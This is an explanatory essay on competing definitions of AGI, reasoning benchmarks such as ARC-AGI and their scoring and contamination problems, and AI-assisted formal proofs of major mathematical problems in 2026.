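The total score more than doubled in two years, but only part of the gain came from better reasoning. Mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning account for 13 of the 30 points gained. Another 10 came from visual and auditory processing, where GPT-4 had scored zero.

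Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, meaning that neither could retain what it learned from new experience. The tests include recalling an address the user mentioned earlier in the day, summarizing the end of a draft novel from the day before, and formatting a balance sheet to a standard discussed that week. Users can work around this by pasting old material back into the conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues call this workaround a "capability contortion", in which a strength in one area hides a weakness in another, and argue that it fails when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context.

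Nobody appears to have published scores for the 2026 models under this definition. In August, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November, still relied on the old table. Astra's score can still be roughly estimated. If Astra is no worse than GPT-5 in any domain, it scores at least 57%. Its success at unfamiliar games suggests that it would also earn some of the three reasoning points GPT-5 missed. But if it still scores zero for storage, because it loses what it learns when a run ends, it can't score more than 90%.

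That upper limit depends on what counts as memory. Many models now run inside a harness, the software that feeds a model its inputs, stores its notes and carries out its actions, so a model can save an address to a file and recall it the next day. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, though they concede that a better harness then makes a model look more intelligent, much as a calculator does for a person. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call the file another contortion, since they say that looking up facts in a database is no substitute for integrated memory. Two graders could therefore differ by up to 10 points on the same model. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which examines how different kinds of AGI definition classify systems, lists several choices that this definition leaves to the grader, including how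 to treat memory, how to weight domains and how to combine them.

*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) examines the points that models still need to reach 100%. Khoja, one of the definition's authors, and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to deal with almost all of them. They cited a spatial reasoning test on which GPT-4o had scored 43.8% and GPT-5 70.8%, against a human average of 88.9%. Their optimism was harder to justify for intuitive physics, where the best models were only slightly better than chance at judging whether a video was physically possible. They thought that only memory storage required a breakthrough, on about the scale of the first reasoning models.

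### How an average hides a missing ability

GPT-5's 57% is an ordinary average of its ten domain scores, so a strength in one domain makes up for a weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that general intelligence doesn't work like this, because reasoning, learning and memory depend on each other. He recalculated the results with the generalized mean, a family of averages in which a single number, *p*, controls how much strengths can compensate for weaknesses:

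*M* = ((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*₁₀^*p*) / 10)^(1/*p*)

The domain scores are *s*₁ to *s*₁₀. With *p* = 1, *M* is their ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, *M* approaches the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the scores. With *p* = −1, *M* is the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores more heavily. As *p* approaches negative infinity, *M* approaches the lowest domain score.

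A single zero makes the geometric mean, the harmonic mean and the minimum all zero. GPT-5 scored 0% on storage, so by those rules it had made no progress towards AGI. Fourati imagines a successor whose storage score rises to 30% while its other scores stay the same. Whether that model counts as a small improvement or a transformation depends on the choice of average. With the published scores, the change raises the ordinary average from 57% to 60%, the geometric mean from 0% to 54%, the harmonic mean from 0% to 49% and the minimum from 0% to 30%.

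Fourati nevertheless reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5 by replacing the zero with one millionth, since a single zero would make the whole mean zero. One billionth would have given about 8%, so the result depends on the replacement as much as on the model's scores. His preferred measure, which averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1, gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%, but it also depends on the replacement. He also notes that 24% is closer than the ordinary average to GPT-5's scores of 10% to 18% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2. This is weak support, because a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of human ability may not be on the same scale.

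His main objection holds despite these problems, and Hendrycks and colleagues largely accept it. They warn that a system could score 90% overall with zero for memory storage and still have disabling amnesia, and they recommend publishing the scores for every domain. The choice of average doesn't affect which systems reach 100%, since that requires full marks in every domain. It matters when people treat a lower score as close enough. Khoja and Hiscott forecast a score above 95%, which a model could reach with little more than half marks for memory. If the overall score were the lowest domain score, the same model would score only about 50%.

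A strict minimum rule would also have the awkward result of giving a very low overall score to a deaf person, because of auditory processing, and to Henry Molaison, because of memory storage.

### Thresholds for forecasters

Forecasters need criteria that someone else can apply years later. Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, has two widely cited questions on AGI. The easier one, on "weakly general AI", requires a single system to do four things:

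- pass a text-based Turing test of the kind set for the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges try to tell the machine from a person;
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, sentences with a pronoun that readers can interpret only by using common sense;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
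- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

Current models almost certainly have the mathematical ability, and GPT-4.5's success in the San Diego experiment suggests that they could pass the Turing test. The conditions about training are harder to satisfy. Developers train models on huge amounts of web text, which includes many SAT questions and guides to old video games, so they would struggle to show that a model had seen fewer than ten exams. The question was still open in the summer of 2026, and it could stay open for some time because nobody has arranged the right demonstration, even if models have the abilities.

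The harder question, on the first "general AI system", requires the system to pass a two-hour Turing test with images and audio, score at least 90% on interview-level programming problems, and average 90% across the subjects of a large multiple-choice exam, with at least 75% in each. The system must also be able to control a robot that assembles a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car from written instructions, so the question is partly a forecast about robotics. A model that cannot do this could still meet every other definition in this section, except OpenAI's charter if it is read to include manual work.

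The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey used a more demanding standard, under which AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. One clear failure in any of these occupations is enough to show that AI doesn't meet the standard. Managing a shop or café is one such occupation, and the AI managers that Wiblin described still struggled with it.

### AGI in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

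For several years, a lot of money depended on whether OpenAI's technology counted as AGI. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, starting an exclusive partnership that has since ended (Ars Technica, *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, 2026). Their agreement gave Microsoft rights only to technology that came before AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it.

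The companies reportedly also considered a financial test that defined AGI as AI that could generate $100 billion in profit. Profit is easy to check but has little to do with intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone, which is not intelligent, has earned billions.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI's board would no longer decide whether the company had achieved AGI. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including models built after AGI, but OpenAI would still stop paying Microsoft a share of its revenue once the panel confirmed AGI.

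OpenAI and Microsoft removed even that condition on 27 April 2026. Under the new terms, set out in OpenAI's *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* (2026), the payments run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported that the clause was gone. When Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era four months later, the claim could no longer cost Microsoft anything. OpenAI had lost a financial motive for making the claim but also no longer had to convince a panel.

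### Whether to drop the term

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues that the term creates an illusion of agreement among people who want quite different things, and recommends that researchers pursue more specific goals. Among the definitions it collects, Marcus's requires flexibility and reliability comparable to human intelligence, while another requires performing every cognitive skill better than the smartest humans. A system could meet the first definition and fall far short of the second.

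Hendrycks and colleagues define several terms more specific than AGI: "recursive AI", which can carry out all of AI research without people; "replacement AI", which makes human labour obsolete; and "cyberwarfare AI", which can run sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure. They note that some of these could arrive before AGI. Someone worried about a fast takeoff can ask whether recursive AI exists, and would learn little more from knowing whether a system counts as AGI.

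OpenAI has put less emphasis on the term AGI. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) compared the company's 2018 charter with the principles that chief executive Sam Altman published in April 2026, and found more about power and present-day politics in the principles. OpenAI still uses the term in *Our principles*, where it anticipates working with "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems.

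Forecasts and contracts need thresholds, as defenders of the term AGI usually point out, but those thresholds don't have to be called AGI. A prediction of "very powerful AI by 2030" is hard to prove wrong, while a prediction that a robot will assemble a model car by then can be tested. Metaculus could rename both its questions without changing any forecast, and OpenAI and Microsoft found that a date and a cap on payments worked better for them.

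A word for generality is still useful because a list of separate abilities doesn't show whether one system has them all, and a system that does can take on work nobody planned for. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points to a workable compromise in which people keep using the term but state beforehand which definition they mean and how they will make the choices it leaves open. The table applies that rule to the models of autumn 2026.

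| Definition | Threshold | Verdict now | Evidence still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Highly autonomous; outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Not shown; no formal declaration | Comparison with workers across jobs sampled by economic value |
| Levels of AGI (Morris and colleagues) | For Competent AGI, the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | Emerging at the last published rating, in 2025 | A fixed list of tasks; ratings of 2026 models |
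| Cognitive framework (Burnell and colleagues) | None set; a percentile for each of ten faculties | No verdict possible | Tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition; human results |
| *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues) | 100%, which requires full marks in all ten domains | Not shown; GPT-5 scored 57%, and no model can pass 90% without memory storage | Scores for 2026 models; a rule on saved notes |
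| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Four tests passed by one system | Open in summer 2026; most of the abilities probably exist | A demonstration within the limits on training data and play |
| Metaculus, general AI | Long Turing test, exams, programming and robotic assembly | Open in summer 2026 | Robotic assembly by the same system that passes the other tests |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Not met | Results for each occupation, to show how many remain |

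## What scores on reasoning benchmarks show: ARC-AGI from o3 to GPT-6 Astra

Companies often cite benchmark scores as evidence that a model is close to AGI, and the ARC-AGI series is a good test of how much such scores prove. François Chollet designed the first version in 2019 to make memorized answers useless. Models have nevertheless gone from very low scores to nearly perfect ones on all three versions. This took more than five years on the first version, little more than one year on the second, and about half a year on the third.

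### The three versions and their scoring

In an ARC-AGI-1 task, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, finds the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In one public task, the first grids contain green outlines on a black background, and the second grids are the same except that every area the green completely encloses is yellow. An answer counts only if every cell is correct, and the score is the percentage of tasks solved. People need about 30 seconds for a typical task. Two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's competition.

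ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format, but a typical task combines several rules or uses symbols whose meaning the test-taker must work out, so it takes people about five minutes. In one public task, a key pairs colours with numbers of holes, and the test-taker colours each larger shape according to how many holes it has. Each task was solved by at least two members of the public.

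ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with 135 games, 110 of them private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, presses a key or clicks on a cell, and sees what changes. The player isn't told the rules or the goal. In a game called cd82, one key rotates a container and another applies paint, and the player has to discover that the goal is to reproduce a pattern in the top left corner. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how Claude Opus 4.7 had identified the effects of both keys by its sixth step but never combined them into a plan and scored zero.

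The scoring, set out in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), rewards efficiency as well as success. Let *h* be the number of actions that a fairly efficient person needed to complete a level on a first attempt, and *a* the number that the model needed. The model's score for a completed level is

*S* = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²

A model that needs twice as many actions as the person therefore gets 25%. ARC Prize stops the run at about five times the human number, when the level would be worth only about 4%. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, so the score for a game with *n* levels is

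*E* = (1·*S*₁ + 2·*S*₂ + … + *n*·*S*ₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + *n*)

Suppose a model completes the first three levels of a five-level game exactly as efficiently as the person. It scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. If it needs twice as many actions on each of those levels, it scores 10%. A further cap prevents fast play on early levels from making up for levels the model never finished. The benchmark score is the average over all games, so it is not the percentage of games the model solved. (The paper's text limits the score for a level to 115%, but its equation squares 1.15 and allows 132%. The difference matters only for a model that is faster than people on some levels and slower on others.)

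ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games because it kept only games that were finished by at least two of the ten people who tried them. OpenAI later estimated from the play logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games, so a score near 100% is well above what a typical person achieves.

### The scores since December 2024

ARC Prize tested o3 in December 2024 with two amounts of computation. With six attempts at each task, o3 scored 75.7% at about $26 per task. With 1,024 attempts, which took about 172 times the computation, it scored 87.5% at about $4,560 per task. ARC Prize also disclosed that OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training tasks. The private test tasks were different but had the same format, and ARC Prize couldn't tell how much the training had helped because it hadn't tested a version without this training.

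Chollet thought at the time that o3 might score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2, even with a lot of computation. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 3.0%. By December 2025, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at $2.20 per task. Several models passed 90% in 2026.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose in the same way, but faster. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July 2026, and Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, extrapolated the trend and expected saturation by the end of the year. Astra reached 99.9% on one of ARC Prize's two harnesses in early September.

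| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 (preview) | 75.7%; 87.5% with 172 times the computation | – | – |
| April 2025 | o3 (released) | – | 3.0% | – |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 37.6% | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
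| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% (standard harness); 99.9% (Provider Adapter harness) |

The scores for Opus 5 come from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The scores for Sol and Astra on the first two versions come from OpenAI's launch post for Astra.

ARC Prize made small changes to ARC-AGI-3's scoring and prompt over this period. Under the original March scoring, a model got no extra credit for using fewer actions than the person, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The best score was then 0.37%, which an April revision raised to 0.50%. ARC Prize later rewrote its prompt to encourage models to carry notes from turn to turn. Its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* explains that it didn't retest six earlier models because that would have cost about $40,000. The earliest scores might therefore be somewhat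 higher under the present prompt. But ARC Prize tested Sol after the prompt change, and Astra still scored eight times as high as Sol on the standard harness.

### The harness dispute

ARC Prize originally ran every model in the same simple harness, without tools, to measure the model's own intelligence and exclude the ingenuity of people who build software around it. An early experiment supported this choice. Researchers at Duke University built a harness around a few public games, and with it Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of a different game, up from zero without it. On a second game, the model scored zero with or without the harness.

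In July 2026 OpenAI objected in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* that the simple harness also distorted the results. The company pointed out that the harness discarded the model's hidden reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record of a game exceeded 175,000 characters. Sol could see its recent moves and brief notes but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every turn.

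OpenAI then ran Sol with two settings from its own products. One keeps the hidden reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarizes old material when the record gets too long. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. The comparison is unsound because OpenAI tested Sol on the 25 public games, while ARC Prize tested Opus 5 on 55 harder private ones. On the original harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the private ones.

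Chollet accepted much of OpenAI's complaint. According to The Decoder, he said that general settings available to every customer were fair, but that a harness built for ARC-AGI-3 or containing knowledge of its format was not allowed. He conceded that using different settings for different companies could create a "parity issue", but thought this acceptable if ARC Prize reported the settings and costs clearly.

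ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for Astra with two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness, at a cost of $26,098, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, at a cost of $18,817. Across the games that Astra solved with both harnesses at the same reasoning setting, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens.

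The standard harness is better for comparing models because ARC Prize has run the rival models on it too. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, Opus 5 scored 30.2% and Sol scored 7.8%. ARC Prize tested Opus 5 only at the "high" reasoning setting, at which Astra scored 54.8%. In its launch table, OpenAI nevertheless set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8% and disclosed the change of harness in a footnote. Many news reports repeated the comparison without the footnote, including one by The Next Web, which corrected itself in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

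The Provider Adapter result better reflects what customers use, since ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding product, Codex, also retain reasoning and compact long conversations. It is arguably also a fairer comparison with people, because human testers could remember their earlier thoughts. ARC Prize still holds that a future AGI should be able to solve the games through the standard harness. That is defensible, because deciding what to write down is a useful skill, but a model can do it badly and still be good at learning games.

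Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter harness even with its reasoning setting at "none", well above its best result on the standard harness. Both scores came from the same model, and the Provider Adapter harness contained no strategies for the games. Astra could probably already learn these games, but lost much of what it had learned when the standard harness discarded it. This seems to fit better than The Next Web's explanation that the software around the model mattered more than how much the model reasoned.

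At the "max" setting of the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize called this a major milestone but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it had said that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and learning to play these games is only one kind of skill.

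### Practice, contamination and faulty questions

Developers can prepare a model for a test without seeing its questions. They can have a model invent thousands of similar tasks and solve them, use a program to check the solutions, and train on the reasoning that led to correct ones. With enough such tasks, even a new private question will closely resemble something from training. The ARC-AGI-3 paper suggests that this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not developers intended it.

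ARC Prize gave Google's Gemini 3 grids of numbers without mentioning ARC-AGI or any colours, but the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning, which matches ARC-AGI's colour code. This suggests that Gemini 3 had seen a lot of ARC-AGI material. The test doesn't show how much that material raised the model's score, since Gemini could have learned the code from public websites and software.

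Agno, which sells tools for building AI agents, showed how much earlier exposure can raise a score. It gave a small Gemini model notes that GPT-5.6 had made on ARC-AGI-3 games, and the small model's score rose from 37.33 to 96.42. Most of the second score reflects what GPT-5.6 had already worked out. This was clearly not a fair test, but training on similar games could also raise scores, though by less, and would be much harder to detect.

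Questions from ordinary benchmarks often end up in models' training data, a problem known as contamination. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems, and a model passes if its repair satisfies a set of automatic tests. OpenAI audited the benchmark in February 2026 and found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also closely examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the benchmark, had tests that rejected correct repairs. A model can pass such a problem by luck or by remembering the original programmer's repair, so a very high score on the benchmark may be a sign of contamination.

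Faulty questions more often make models look worse than they are. Epoch AI, a research organization, published a corrected version of its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath in June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of the problems. A model that solved one of those problems could lose the point because the answer key was wrong. Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4, the hardest set of problems, but part of any rise from 2025 scores comes from the corrections.

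New questions are the best protection against contamination, and OpenAI's launch post for Astra reports a test that used them. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on the original benchmark and Sol scored 78.5%. OpenAI then built a version from flaws of the previous three months, on which Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. The new flaws may have been harder to exploit, but Astra's perfect score on the original did not mean it could exploit any known flaw. Its lead over Sol was larger on the new flaws, so familiarity with the old ones can't explain all of its improvement over Sol.

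Scores on even a sound benchmark can change after publication. According to The Next Web, Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch post and found that five figures had changed. The FrontierMath score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points between runs. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford more harshly called it "benchmaxxing", meaning repeating a test under different conditions until the number improves. Some of the changes favoured Anthropic's models, so the episode is better evidence of careless reporting than of deliberate manipulation. A gap of three or four points between two models usually deserves little attention.

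### Cost

It is hard to judge a model's efficiency from its score without knowing how much computation it used. o3's second result in December 2024 was 12 points higher than its first, but it cost $4,560 per task, while a person would have done the same work for roughly $5. OpenAI's launch table for Astra gives each model's best score at any reasoning setting and omits the costs.

Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 at a cost of about $340 for each of the 55 private games. ARC Prize paid human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished, so Astra cost roughly 20 times as much. Costs can fall quickly, though, and ARC-AGI-3 only includes games that people can play for less. Human work would cost much more on a hard math problem, which might take a specialist months.

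### Saturation and validity

ARC-AGI-1 can no longer distinguish the leading models. The five with scores in OpenAI's table are all between 97.5% and 98.5%. Sol and Astra differ by one point on ARC-AGI-1 but by 55 points on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting, which also leaves little room for a much better model to score higher.

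Validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it claims to measure, is a harder problem. ARC-AGI-1 was supposed to measure adaptation to novelty. But by December 2024, a large ensemble of programs from ARC Prize's competition could score 81% on one of its private sets, although the programs used little compute and couldn't do anything else. A similarly narrow system won the ARC-AGI-3 preview competition in August 2025 with 12.58%. It was a small neural network that learned to predict which actions would change the picture, then tried those. General-purpose models still scored below 1% the following March, though on different games. A narrow system can therefore outscore a much more general one, and readers can't tell from the score alone which kind of system earned it.

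Even for a general model, ARC-AGI-3 measures only part of what Chollet means by intelligence, because his definition takes a system's earlier experience into account. The scoring formula counts the moves a model makes during a game, but not its practice in training. Two models that learn a game in 50 moves receive the same score, even if one of them has already trained on a million similar games.

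Models rank differently on other broad tests than on ARC-AGI-3. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of difficult questions by experts in many academic subjects. With tools, Opus 5 scored 63.6% on it and Astra 57.2%, although Astra scored about twice as high as Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3. Willison noted at Astra's launch that Artificial Analysis's index of many tests placed Astra level with Sol, at 61. These results don't show that ARC-AGI-3 is a bad test, because knowing a lot and learning quickly are different abilities and a single benchmark can't measure both.

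### Two explanations for fast saturation

Models may have saturated these benchmarks so quickly because their general ability is growing fast, or because developers can train models for almost any kind of test once they know what it looks like. Both could easily contribute, and the question is how much each does.

The launch of Opus 5 produced the most direct evidence so far. Guanghan Ning, who maintains a private benchmark of puzzle games called Witness, measured a much smaller improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 than ARC Prize did, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a puzzle that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. We would expect this pattern if Anthropic had trained Opus 5 on games like those in ARC-AGI-3, though the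 results don't establish that it did.

Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, replied that one bad result on an unusual game could be an isolated weakness, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning agreed that Opus 5 had improved on Witness overall. He expects progress on interactive puzzles to resemble progress on coding benchmarks, where developers first concentrated on a prominent target and then extended the skill as researchers added harder cases. If he is right, training for a test can lead to general ability, but the test score will rise before general ability does.

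Astra's other results also point to a mixture. According to OpenAI's launch post, Astra scored 41.4% on the workflow test AutomationBench, more than double Sol's 18.1%. On Terminal-Bench Science, where models do scientific work through a computer's command line, the score rose from 22.4% to 64.6%. Practice at grid games can't easily explain either gain. But Astra barely improved on DeepSWE, a software engineering test (72.7% to 74.1%), or on LifeSciBench, a biology test (59.9% to 60.3%). OpenAI says it gave Astra "targeted training for professional environments", so even the gains outside ARC-AGI could partly reflect practice at particular kinds of work.

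ARC Prize designs each version of ARC-AGI to be hard for the models of its day, so first scores would be low however fast general ability was growing. The released o3 scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2 soon after the benchmark appeared, and a year later the best model scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3. The lower first score on ARC-AGI-3 therefore doesn't support the sceptical view that general ability isn't growing.

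A better experiment would use several kinds of unpublished tasks. The designers would choose tasks that ordinary people can learn, without checking which ones current models fail. They would give several generations of models a single attempt each, in the same harness, and compare the improvement with those models' improvement on published tests. Suppose three successive models score 10%, 30% and 60% on a published benchmark. If they score about 10%, 25% and 50% on the unpublished tasks, most of the improvement is general. If they score 10%, 12% and 15%, most of it comes from preparing for the published test.

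No one has published such a comparison on a large scale. Witness comes closest, but it is one researcher's collection of games, all in a single genre. The tasks in such a comparison would also be hard to keep secret, because evaluators have to send them through a company's servers to test its commercial model. Evaluators would therefore need new tasks for each later round.

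## Results outside benchmarks: open mathematical problems and paid work

Open mathematical problems and paid work exist for reasons other than testing AI, so they avoid some weaknesses of benchmarks. An unsolved problem has no answer key that could leak into training data, and a client pays only for something useful. So far, reasoning models have done far better at open problems than at paid work.

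### What a formal proof settles

In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president posted that GPT-5 had solved ten open mathematical problems. The mathematician who maintains the list of those problems called this a serious misreading, because the model had only found already published solutions. OpenAI deleted the post. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) contrasts this episode with OpenAI's announcement in August 2026 that an internal model had solved ten open problems, one dating from 1999. This time the company published 249 pages of manuscript and formal proofs that a computer could check.

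A formal proof spells out every step in a programming language, usually Lean. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from Lean's axioms and the steps before it. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written kernels in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to occur in the others. Language models often state falsehoods, but a sound kernel rejects a false step whether a person or a model wrote it.

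*Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, by noze, describes some questions that the kernel leaves open. An author can add an axiom that assumes what the proof was supposed to show, or leave a gap marked with the placeholder "sorry", but software can easily find both. It is harder to establish that the theorem in the file matches the famous problem. If an author defined prime numbers wrongly, the kernel would still accept a flawless proof about the wrong numbers, so someone who knows the subject has to read the statement and its definitions.

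### From Erdős problems to Navier–Stokes

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems that vary widely in difficulty. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had resolved one of the better-known ones, the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* calls this the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem.

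Announcements like this usually leave out the problems the model failed to solve. Epoch AI's set of 68 open Erdős problems gives a better idea of the success rate. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, working within a fixed budget, solved 2 of them, or about 3%. It might have solved more with more computation, but models can't yet solve every problem mathematicians give them.

On 8 September OpenAI announced a much more important result, on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Whether smooth three-dimensional flows always stay smooth is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each. OpenAI's agents resolved a version in which an outside force acts on the fluid, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. The official problem accepts a breakdown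 under a smooth outside force as a solution. About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, or roughly a century of agent time, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) adds that several mathematicians coordinated the agents but did not contribute subject expertise.

Human experts had nevertheless brought the problem closer to a solution. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted related results he had obtained with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. They had built on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa started, as the blog Computational Complexity (2026) notes. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's, though nobody outside their team had checked it yet, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number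 puzzle & fluid equations*.

OpenAI formalized its entire Navier-Stokes result in Lean, and three days later the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) described the problem as "apparently" settled. Later BBC reporting, summarized in UA.News' *Інститут Клея не вирішив, чи дати $1 млн за розв’язання гіпотези Рімана*, was more cautious, saying that mathematicians had not yet confirmed the result as confidently as the Riemann proof that followed.

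In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Understanding AI counts 706 significant results among them. Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, according to The Next Web. McBurnett (2026), an outside programmer, reports in *After the heroes* that he downloaded all the formal proofs and found them internally consistent, though he didn't claim to understand them. His check supports the logic of the proofs, but it doesn't show that each Lean statement matches the problem in the manuscript's title or that each result matters.

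### The Riemann Hypothesis

The Riemann Hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function. For complex numbers *s* with a real part above 1, the function is the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

and mathematicians have a standard way of extending it to other values of *s*. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. According to the hypothesis, every other zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. The positions of the zeros determine how far the number of primes strays from mathematicians' best estimate, and if the hypothesis is true, it strays as little as possible.

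OpenAI's October release included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis and requires only that the real parts of the zeros stay below some fixed number less than 1. Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, had never expected to see a proof in his lifetime. He said it used many ideas that people had toyed with but never managed to put together.

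On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis. Their proof also covers a generalized version for related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. He published 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note, but no conventional paper. A day later the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops the language, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports its main library, certified the statement and the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they used several proof-checking kernels, two of which come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. They also ran the checks on an inert export so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

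Specialists could confirm that this was the right theorem without reading all 17 million lines, because its statement is short enough to check by eye, along with the definitions behind it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already described a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. In words, the statement is that for every complex number *s* other than 1, if ζ(*s*) = 0 and *s* is not a negative even integer, then the real part of *s* is 1/2.

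Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo and Andrew Sutherland at MIT ran their own checks and found no errors. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a version of about 76,000 lines, which Rubinstein also checked, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The hypothesis now seems about as certain to be true as any new theorem. The Clay Mathematics Institute has not yet decided whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

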